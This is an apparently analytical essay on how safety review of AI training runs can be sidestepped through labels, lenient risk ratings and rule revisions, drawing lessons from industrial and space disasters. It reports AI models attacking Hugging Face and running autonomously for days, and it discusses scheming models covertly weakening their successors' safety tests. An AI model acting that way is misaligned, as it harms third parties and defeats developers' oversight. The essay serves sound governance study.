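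The reactor openings were 28 inches wide, but the pipe was 20. The reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed bends, and flexible bellows joined it to the reactor at each end. The official Court of Inquiry reported in 1975 that the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated the forces that the pressure would exert on a bent pipe between two bellows, or consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide. The works engineer had left earlier in 1974, and the site had no qualified mechanical engineer who might have seen the problem.

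The plant restarted on 1 April. On 1 June, the bypass failed and the escaping cyclohexane exploded, killing 28 people. Some engineers have since argued that a smaller pipe broke first, but the inquiry's criticism of the bypass design applies whichever pipe broke first.

The staff wanted to restart production, saw the bypass as a fairly simple piece of pipework, and sincerely meant it to be temporary. The inquiry did not describe a scheme to avoid safety checks. Meaning the pipe to be temporary did not make it less dangerous, because it had to withstand the same pressure on its first day as a permanent one. The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant. OSHA's later rule on management of change requires employers to consider in advance how long a change needs to last.

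### Last-minute steps at Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew was about to seal the well and leave it for another rig to bring into production later. The industry calls this step temporary abandonment, but oil and gas push upwards just as hard during it as at any other time.

BP's engineers changed the abandonment procedure several times in the final days, and the last version reached the rig on the morning of 20 April. Under that version, the crew was to replace heavy drilling mud with much lighter seawater, down to more than 3,000 feet below the seabed, before setting a second cement plug. The mud's weight had been helping to hold down the oil and gas. Without it, the well depended on the cement at the bottom, which failed. The crew also misread a pressure test that should have warned them. The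 well blew out that evening, and the explosion killed 11 people.

The national commission that investigated the disaster found no evidence that BP had put these changes through a formal risk assessment. BP's engineers revised the abandonment steps without using the company's management-of-change procedure. The well was weeks behind schedule, and the commission observed that many of the decisions that increased risk also saved time, whether or not anyone intended that.

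An AI team can also alter a run already under way, for example by replacing some of the RL tasks late at night because the model has stopped improving. Each change may be a single line in a configuration file. If the reviewers approved the run at the start without specifying what the team could change, the finished run may differ from the one they approved without their knowing.

### Two disputes over released models

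AI companies have publicly released models under labels such as "experimental". On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model so far, as an experimental model. Within days, anyone with a free account could use it. Google had not yet published a model card, which describes a model and the results of its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. She said that such releases let the company gather feedback from limited use before a full launch, and that Google had already tested the model for safety.

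The model card appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking an international commitment to be open about safety testing, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Google's reason for the label was common in software development. But a model's risk to the public depends on what it can do and who can use it, and by April a very large number of people could use this one.

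OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, its longer equivalent of a model card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get one. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, added in May that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was less intelligent than the company's o3 model. OpenAI then published some of its safety results on a new web page.

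The explanation makes sense, because a company that has examined a stronger model already knows something about the dangers of a weaker one. But a weaker model can still behave worse in some respects. Independent researchers reported that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful or hostile answers more often than the older GPT-4o. A comparison of overall intelligence would not have revealed this. A model can also lose the "frontier" label without changing, when its developer makes a better one.

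The companies now have less freedom to choose these labels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published the day after GPT-4.1's release, covers frontier models meant for external release, as well as smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. In California, SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law defines "frontier" by training compute, so a developer cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that a model is less capable than its best one.

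SB 53 still exempts some releases based on their purpose. Giving a model to outsiders does not count as "deploying" it if the main purpose is to have them help develop or evaluate it. Google's reason for the Gemini release comes fairly close to this wording, although a company would find it hard to argue that a free app open to everyone was mainly an evaluation.

Both disputes were about what a company published at release, so they are only indirect evidence about training. Outsiders could compare Google's label with a product they were using, but a training run's label normally stays inside the company, where only employees and perhaps an auditor can compare it with the work.

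### Research models and smaller runs

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 applied to RL on its latest models "intended for deployment". This wording suggests that a model meant only for research is less dangerous, which is true of some risks, such as a customer using the model to help build a weapon. But a research model can still attack the company's network during training, and employees may use it heavily.

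Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems are in service. Such a model could write code and run experiments for years without becoming a product. They also examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release, and some texts explicitly included internal use. A team and a regulator could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a research model was intended for deployment.

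The smaller-scale training that OpenAI continued during the pause was exempt because of its size, which is easier to check than its purpose. Stix and colleagues think small, specialised systems are usually less likely to pose severe risks, but mention models that monitor other models as a possible exception. A short fine-tune that made such a monitor less likely to flag problems could affect every large run that relied on it.

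Purpose can also be a reason for more review. OpenAI required its strictest security for all cyber-related work, including work that did not involve Astra. Relying on a team's stated purpose is safer when it leads to more scrutiny than when it leads to less, because a team has no obvious reason to falsely claim a dangerous purpose. A team could still omit that its work was cyber-related, but the tasks in the training environment would probably reveal it.

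### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic is taking towards them. One step is a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model in research aimed at developing later models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses gains in its own abilities to improve itself further. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt.

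The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommended a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for about a sixth of the time before the next one arrived, and a 60-day wait for two-thirds. The research would slow down by less than that because researchers could keep using the previous model.

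Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The delay matters more if AI already contributes a lot to the research. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

To apply a 14-day waiting rule, somebody has to decide when training ended and whether the model advances the frontier. Developers often fine-tune a model again after its main RL run, and researchers can start using a checkpoint before training is complete. The rule should therefore specify whether it covers earlier checkpoints and whether further training restarts the waiting period.

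The exemption for safety work is a harder case. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. Its author's coding agent once ignored a rule written in capitals twice, and he expects a company's written rule to work little better. The criticism is reasonable, though an outside assessor could make the rule more credible. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR could in principle examine a sample of the projects that used a new model during its first two weeks.

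Without the exemption, safety researchers would have to wait for the best tools along with everyone else, which might make the next model less safe. However, Stix and colleagues warn that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to automate AI research or even to replace safety researchers. This danger applies to safety work in particular, since such a model could weaken the tests that its successors have to pass. Safety projects can reasonably skip the 14-day wait, but they still need a review of what the new model is allowed to do.

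### One project with two defensible labels

Suppose that a week after training a new frontier model, a team uses it to write 10,000 long programming tasks. The team then trains a smaller research model on the tasks with RL, rewarding it for finding and reporting its own mistakes. The RL run uses 2% as much compute as the company's largest run.

| Question | Case for the lighter category | Case for the stricter category |
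|---|---|---|
| Is the model intended for deployment? | The team plans to delete the smaller model after the experiment | If the tasks work well, the company will use them to train its next product |
| Is the work small in scale? | The run uses 2% of the compute of the largest run | The experiment prepares a much larger run with the same tasks |
| Is it safety work? | People can oversee a model more easily if it admits its mistakes | A model that finds its mistakes also completes more tasks, including tasks in AI research |

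All six statements in the table can be true at once, so the team leader could honestly choose the lighter category and a reviewer could reasonably insist on the stricter one. Pressing the team about its purpose wouldn't help, because the project has two purposes.

A company would probably do better to classify mixed-purpose projects by what will happen to their results. Putting them all in the stricter category would be simple, but so much safety research also makes models more useful that the exemption might then cover very little. If the team deletes both the smaller model and the tasks, the experiment contributes little to the next product beyond what the researchers have learned. If the company wants to keep the tasks for that product, it can allow the experiment now and block access to the tasks until someone has reviewed their wider use.

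### Ending the exemption on a fixed date

A temporary exemption should have an expiry date from the start, and the work should stop on that date unless somebody renews the exemption. Otherwise, the company depends on someone remembering to end work that seems to be going well. For a training run, the exemption should also have a compute limit, since a team that receives more processors can do several months' planned work in a few weeks.

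Renewals also need a limit. If a team can extend an exemption every month by ticking a box, the exemption is effectively permanent. One solution is to allow a single short renewal, approved by someone outside the team, and to require full review after that.

An expiry date limits how long people are exposed to a danger but does not make the work safe in the meantime. A three-month limit would not have prevented the explosion at Flixborough, because the bypass failed after two months. Even the shortest exempt run therefore needs basic checks, such as whether the model has network access and whether monitoring is on.

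### Reviewing work before its use changes

A company can also let research go ahead but require review before anyone uses the results for something else. American law treats new chemicals in roughly this way. A manufacturer may make small quantities for research without first notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, but it must give at least 90 days' notice before it begins ordinary commercial production.

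For an AI model, this review should happen before a team uses the weights from an exempt run in a product, trains them further or merges them into another model. It should cover the exempt run itself as well as any later changes. Reviewers who looked only at changes made since the experiment would be treating an unreviewed model as an approved baseline.

As with a gate before RL, a developer will be reluctant to refuse a model it has already paid for. It can reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance not to use a refused model and by setting aside enough compute to repeat the work from an approved checkpoint. This is expensive, so teams would have a reason to seek full review at the start when they expect an experiment to become a product.

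### Limiting what exempt weights can do

Restricting how something may be used reduces the need to guess at its purpose. Stix and colleagues found that limits on internal access and use recurred across several industries that handle dangerous research, including experimental aircraft, new chemicals and new pesticides. In the United States, the operator of an experimental aircraft may fly it only for its certified purpose and may not carry passengers or cargo for payment. Researchers can usually test a new pesticide on a small plot without a permit, but they must destroy any food crop grown there or feed it only to laboratory animals, unless regulators have set a safe limit for residues.

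In each case, the "experimental" label takes away some of the ordinary uses of the thing. A developer could attach similar conditions to the weights from an exempt training run:

- They stay in an isolated cluster, and only named people can use them.
- They do not write training data for other models or score other models' answers.
- They do not write code or run experiments for the company's general research.
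- The team deletes them on a fixed date unless reviewers approve another use.

Under these conditions, a team would gain much less by calling its work research to avoid a review, because the resulting model would be useful only for research. The company can also use access records to check that the conditions are met. Stix and colleagues recommend a similar but broader system, with written policies on who may use an advanced internal model and under what conditions, a dedicated team to apply those policies, and a board to oversee internal deployment.

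Limits on weights do not cover what researchers learn from a run. A researcher who finds in an exempt run that a training method works very well can use it in the next large run, even after deleting the model. This is often the purpose of the experiment, and banning such reuse would be pointless. The large run needs its own review, and the file for that review should mention the exempt experiments that led to it.

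### Emergency approval

Sometimes a team can't wait for review. If attackers find a way around a model that detects misuse, the company may need to retrain that model within hours. If the gate has no emergency procedure, people are more likely to mislabel urgent work to avoid it.

Nuclear regulation offers a fairly strict model. In an emergency, American reactor operators may depart from their licence conditions if they must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would be enough. A licensed senior operator must approve the step beforehand, and the plant must notify the NRC, normally within an hour.

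An AI developer could let a named senior person approve an emergency run for a day or two, provided the reason is recorded and the run makes only the smallest change that would solve the problem. Someone who took no part in the decision would review it within a week. If that reviewer would have refused the run, the company should stop using the new weights and return to the last approved version. The rule should define an emergency as a threat of harm, so that a release date does not count as one.

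## Lowering the risk rating or changing the criterion

A team can describe a run accurately and still avoid most of the review, because many gates set the amount of review by how dangerous somebody judges the work to be. The run can go ahead if that person rates the danger low, postpones the rating, or applies a rule the company has just relaxed.

A lowered risk rating or a changed criterion is harder to audit than a false label. Auditors can detect a false label by checking technical records, but "acceptable risk" is a judgement, and honest people will sometimes judge too leniently.

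### Foam on the space shuttle

The space shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam, and pieces often broke off during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. NASA's design rules forbade this and required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped one foot. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged the orbiter on every flight. With each safe landing, engineers and managers became more inclined to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

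On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the space shuttle's tank near a strut that joined it to the orbiter, and gouged the insulation on a booster rocket. NASA's photographic specialists recommended classing the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier loss from that spot that it knew of. The shuttle programme's control board decided against this and instead gave the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy.

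| Category | What it meant | What it required before the next launch |
|---|---|---|
| In-Flight Anomaly | Something had gone wrong that might threaten the vehicle or crew | A specific NASA organisation had to resolve the problem or prove that it was no threat |
| Action | Somebody had a task with a due date | Nothing, and the launch review did not have to discuss it |
| Accepted risk | NASA understood the threat, could not eliminate it and thought it unlikely to recur | Managers had to agree that the threat was tolerable |
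| Not a safety-of-flight issue | NASA understood the matter and saw no threat | Nothing further on safety grounds |

NASA used the last two categories as grounds for closing an anomaly. NASA did not have to close an action before a launch. The control board wanted a report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The report's deadline later slipped until after the planned return of the following flight, Columbia. NASA had therefore scheduled two launches before it expected to learn the cause. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same place struck Columbia during launch. The orbiter broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

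Managers had discussed the foam in October, at the review before the first of the two launches. The rationale on a briefing slide was that the design had not changed and that foam had caused no serious damage in 112 flights. But the design had changed, and the record of safe flights did not explain why the foam came off. The managers agreed to call the foam an accepted risk, though it hardly fitted NASA's definition of one. Foam had come off repeatedly, and nobody could explain why only the left side of the fitting shed it.

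NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% probability that no foam would come off the same area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in two launches is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This estimate relies partly on hindsight, because the seven losses include one on Columbia's last flight and two that NASA had overlooked. But the safety office had left out three losses that NASA already knew about.

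The investigators thought that a more serious classification might have kept Columbia on the ground, or made managers respond differently when they heard about the strike during its flight. There is some reason to doubt this, because the stricter category had evidently become quite easy to satisfy. After the first known foam loss from that spot, in 1983, NASA closed the anomaly once it had repaired the orbiter's tiles, and the launch review's documents did not mention correcting the cause. In 1992, one office closed an anomaly about the foam as an accepted risk, while another closed its own as no safety issue. That year, NASA also launched a shuttle before closing the foam anomaly from the previous flight. Still, under the stricter category, somebody would have had to explain before the next launch why launching was safe.

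NASA had a procedure for revising its analysis of a hazard when a design changed, but none for revising it when something went wrong. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If a model unexpectedly breaks out of a test environment, the developer has learned something about the danger, and the old risk rating should lapse even though the model's weights haven't changed.

### Hazards without a rating

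A missing risk rating is harder to notice than a low one. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of the inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister.

New regulations in 2002 had required safety cases for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared most of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team finished it. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* states in its summary of findings that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards, including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, were in both groups, so the two figures cannot be added.

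At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them. BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*).

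The project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a guide from the British regulator, lists some of the errors behind the safety case:

- It credited the compartment with a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist.
- It stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, although crews used it routinely throughout the flight.
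- It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, whereas by 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight.

Maintenance staff could have corrected the last figure from their own records, but hardly any of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed.

Counting the hazards without a rating would have exposed the problem in 2004, and somebody could have refused to accept the work until every hazard had one. This crude check takes no knowledge of aircraft, and a computer could do the same for a training run. It would not have shown whether the ratings were right.

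### Are safety cases only paperwork?

OpenAI wants a safety case before any frontier RL run starts or continues, so it matters whether the Nimrod aircraft's safety case was unusually bad. The main objection to safety cases is that their writers usually know the conclusion in advance. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, everyone involved assumed it was safe, and they treated the safety case as a record of what they already believed.

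Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that they tended to reach the conclusion the customer wanted and were written to show that equipment was safe instead of to find out how it might be dangerous. He called the result "paper safety". The documents were enormous, some of the consultants who wrote them had never seen the aircraft, and auditors checked the procedure without asking whether the argument was sound. Witnesses at an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, had made similar complaints, so the problem also existed outside the armed forces.

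AI developers face the same temptations. A developer whose last five models caused no disaster during training may assume that the sixth is safe too. If the team starts writing its safety case after the cluster is reserved, it is likely to produce what the safety engineer Tim Kelly calls an "apologetic" one. In such a case, the writers discover a weakness after the design is final and look for reasons why it doesn't matter, because a redesign would cost too much.

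Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them, but write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line operators and maintainers a major part in the work. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid argued that a safety case should claim that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed. The Military Aviation Authority still requires safety cases and devotes a chapter of its manual to how they go wrong.

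The Nimrod case partly supports this reply. Anyone who read BAE Systems' reports properly could have seen that many hazards were open and unclassified, and without a safety case the ministry would probably not have had a list of them. The process lacked a reader with the time and authority to object.

The reply is less reassuring for AI because reviewers of a training run may face dangers that nobody has yet described, whereas a competent engineer can recognise the hazard of fuel near a hot pipe. A good safety case can show that the developer has dealt with the known dangers, but it is weak evidence that there are no others, and readers of a long document can easily miss the difference. The practical lesson is to have the engineers who operate the cluster help write the case, start it before the design is final, and ask a separate person to write the best argument against going ahead.

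### Were the Hugging Face models Critical?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had been treating as "High" in cyber capability, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that four days later, several outside specialists argued that the attack appeared to meet the definition of "Critical".

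OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a general duty to have safeguards during development. For Critical cyber capability, it also requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard.

A model reaches Critical if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws, "of all severity levels", in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought the breach met the criterion on a plain reading. He conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more serious exploit than the models had used, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system.

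That doubt affects only the first of the two definitions. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target, whether the method of attack was new, and how general the models' instructions were. OpenAI could look for some of these answers in its logs, but the outside specialists could not. The public facts made their claim plausible but did not settle it.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review with external advisers and would publish a technical report. Investigating before deciding is reasonable, but the framework's section on these decisions sets no deadline for the Safety Advisory Group to decide after an incident. It requires only that the tests be done before deployment, and it allows the group to ask for further research.

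The framework commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. But starting work on a safeguard protects much less than having it in place. OpenAI applied a better rule to Astra in August, when it acted on doubt alone.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. This request is fair, because explaining why a serious incident fell below the threshold would help people apply it next time and make it harder to change quietly.

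### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An earlier dispute concerned the wording of the requirement. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project warned that OpenAI might have skipped safeguards against misalignment, meant for cases where a model deceives its developers or works against their intentions. According to Nolan's summary, OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this autonomy.

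The phrase does appear in the OpenAI framework, but in the table column that describes risks. The neighbouring column, which lists safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and does not repeat the condition. The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the table's layout better.

OpenAI's reading has some support too. If the danger arises only in an autonomous model, other models have little need for the safeguard. A second table in the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capability, which suggests that the drafters connected these safeguards with autonomy. I don't think either reading is absurd, but a company that interprets its own rule has an obvious interest in the less demanding one.

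The framework lists a model's lack of autonomous capability among the claims a developer can make to show that a misaligned model would do no severe harm. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the dispute by writing the report and arguing in it that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long, which would have given reviewers a claim to test. OpenAI skipped the report, so there is no comparable record of that judgement.

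That judgement was also difficult to make. OpenAI classed long-range autonomy as a subject for research because its account of the danger was not yet mature, and it had not set milestones for the safeguards. The lighter treatment therefore depended on the models lacking an ability that the company was still learning to assess. By July, the models in the Hugging Face breach had reportedly operated on their own for days. Models like these would need safeguards even on OpenAI's reading, and Johnston asked where those safeguards were.

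### When a company revises its own rules

A developer can also rate a model correctly but change what the rating requires. Some changes are clearly necessary, because companies wrote their first policies before anyone had tried to apply them. In 2025, OpenAI dropped the levels "low" and "medium" from its framework because they had played no part in the work. It also removed persuasion because that risk did not fit its new criteria, which focus on harms such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI explained these changes in the framework itself, as a company should.

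The same revision split an older category, "model autonomy". OpenAI kept self-improvement among the capabilities it tracks most closely and moved long-range autonomy to the research list. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had a particular model in mind, but the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute ten months later centered on long-range autonomy. A policy revision made in good faith can therefore still weaken a requirement that later matters.

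Anthropic's change in May 2025 came much closer to a decision. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model. The standard was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, but the new version no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to systems that process the weights. There is a reasonable case for the change, since some employees need such access to do their jobs, stopping a determined one is far harder than keeping out most criminals, and a standard that no company can meet is of little use. But the timing made it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had corrected an unrealistic rule or relaxed one it was about to miss.

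In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, less careful developers may take the lead, leaving nobody safer. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine but do not stop a run.

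The argument about competitors is serious, and a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure was perhaps never worth much. The argument's weakness is that the company itself judges how close and how careless its rivals are. Anthropic's later decision to delay pretraining shows that it can still pause when it wants to, but a commitment is most useful when the company does not want to pause.

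Checking whether the old rule would have blocked something the company is about to do helps to distinguish fixing a rule from evading it. If it would have, the revision has the effect of a waiver but doesn't name the person who accepted the shortfall. The new rule isn't necessarily worse, but someone should write down the reasons for the change as carefully as they would for a waiver.

### Adjusting to a less careful rival

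OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements for a type of capability if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

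This makes some sense for misuse by customers. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing it. The public acknowledgement is a valuable condition because it lets others criticise a concession that would otherwise be private.

The argument is much weaker for training. A model that attacks or escapes from its developer's network adds danger whatever a rival has released, and two such models are more dangerous than one. A company could therefore apply the clause only to safeguards against misuse after release, not to those that contain a model during training.

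The requirement to stay ahead of the rival does not set a fixed minimum. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and a careful company scores nine while a careless one scores four. The careful company could drop to five and still be ahead. If the careless company then dropped to two, the careful one could drop to three. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this, but the company makes that assessment itself, at a time when it is losing customers.

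### A rating before the next run

A rating deadline is most useful when it falls before the next step in the work. NASA's control board set a calendar date 25 days after the next planned launch, too late to protect anyone on that flight. For a training run, the developer should require the rating before anyone resumes training from the same checkpoint or gives the model more access. The developer should also set a calendar limit, perhaps two weeks after a serious incident, because employees may keep using the model even when nobody is training it.

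A deadline can produce a careless rating if people feel obliged to choose something in time. A model that hasn't been rated by the deadline should therefore move automatically into the stricter category and stay there until somebody has rated it. Under this rule, the Nimrod's fire hazard would have counted as catastrophic for as long as it was unclassified, and OpenAI would have treated both models in the Hugging Face breach as Critical while it investigated. A team that wants to continue then has a reason to finish the assessment, whereas under a lenient default it benefits from delay.

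An outside accusation should not be enough to place a model in the stricter category, because a competitor could then stop a training run by making one. A better trigger is a recorded event that matches part of the definition, such as the model attacking a real system without being told to. The developer would also have to allow the tests needed for the rating, in an isolated environment, because otherwise the model could never leave the stricter category.

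The same default suits unclear wording, so when a rule has two reasonable readings, the team follows the stricter one until the company publishes a clarification. Under this default, OpenAI would have written the misalignment report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The report could have been short if the evidence of limited autonomy was as good as OpenAI believed.

None of this prevents a wrong rating. The Nimrod project team eventually rated the fire hazard but got it badly wrong. Checking the maintenance records would have corrected the estimate for fuel leaks. Reviewers should therefore compare each rating with what has actually happened. For a model, that means checking the records of incidents and blocked attempts in earlier runs. If these contradict the rating, the developer should reopen it.

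### Keeping new rules away from pending runs

A run under review should stay under the rules that applied when the team submitted it, and a relaxed rule should apply only to later runs. The same principle works for releases. In May 2025, Anthropic could have narrowed its security standard only for future models and kept Claude Opus 4 under the old one. If the model did not meet the old standard, a named executive could have signed a waiver stating that protection against some insiders was incomplete. The release might have gone ahead on the same day, but everyone would have known what risk the company had accepted.

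A developer should usually apply stricter rules at once, unlike looser ones. If it discovers that its monitoring misses a certain kind of attack, it makes no sense to finish a three-month run under the old requirements. This will annoy teams that planned in good faith, so the developer should give them time or computing power to adapt.

A team could try to escape the freeze by withdrawing its application and resubmitting the run after the rule has changed. The freeze should therefore cover the run's lineage, so that if the new application starts from the same checkpoint and uses much the same tasks, the old rule still applies for a fixed period, say three months.

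A bad rule may then delay a harmless run, and the remedy is again a waiver. If reviewers sign the same waiver every month, the rule probably needs changing, and the company can cite those cases to support the change.

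## Who assigns the category and who can refuse

A run with an accurate label and an honest risk rating can still start when it shouldn't if nobody who sees the danger can stop it. Reviewers need to be independent of the people who want the run to start, and they need the authority to block it. The burden of proof often decides the outcome, because most evidence about a new technology is inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence lets the run go ahead if the reviewer has to show that it is dangerous, but stops it if the team has to show that it is safe enough.

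### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets, but the rings in one joint failed in the cold that morning, and hot gas burned through. Later that year, a presidential commission led by William Rogers published its account of the decision to launch.

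Each joint had a second ring as a backup. In December 1982, NASA stopped counting on the second ring and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so it issued a waiver in March 1983 and kept flying.

After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the first ring in one joint had never sealed and that gas had eroded the second. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, which marks a problem serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for six flights in a row, so the same person decided both that the problem was serious and that each flight could go ahead. The senior officials who gave final approval for launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

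Challenger's last flight did not need a seventh waiver. Mulloy testified that the staff who tracked problems had mistakenly marked this one as closed, so it did not come up as a constraint at the launch review.

### The teleconference

On 27 January, the forecast for the next morning was far colder than for any earlier launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. They explained this to NASA managers in a teleconference that evening, and Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the joints below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

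The NASA managers disputed the evidence. The coldest flight had the worst leak of gas past a ring, but a flight at 75°F had also leaked, so the engineers' charts showed no clear link with temperature. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another Marshall manager, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that the managers had stopped listening. The senior manager present told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. Thiokol's representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it.

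Lund told the commission that they had tried and failed to prove the motor would not work. Boisjoly said this reversed the usual burden of proof, since a contractor normally had to show that it was ready to fly.

The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged rings. Better evidence was available from also counting the flights without damage, as the commission did. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had heat damage to the rings, compared with all four at 63°F or colder. The commission estimated that Challenger's failed joint was at about 28°F. Every earlier shuttle had come home, so these figures would not have proved that the joint would fail, but they would have been ample reason to wait if NASA had needed proof that the launch was safe.

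Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference. Marshall's safety staff reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development, so they had little independence. The officials who gave the final approval never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them under pressure. She described a "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually accepts a departure from its own standards because each instance ends without disaster. Each time an O-ring was damaged, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to think it would stay within limits, and took their conclusion through the official reviews, so the next damaged ring looked normal.

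Vaughan saw the teleconference in much the same way. Marshall's managers always challenged contractors hard and expected numbers. Thiokol had not recommended against a launch at this stage before, and its engineers now had to defend that advice by the same standard, which their worry about cold rubber did not meet. On this account, the burden of proof could be reversed without anyone intending it, because managers ordinarily demanded data from whoever wanted to change the plan.

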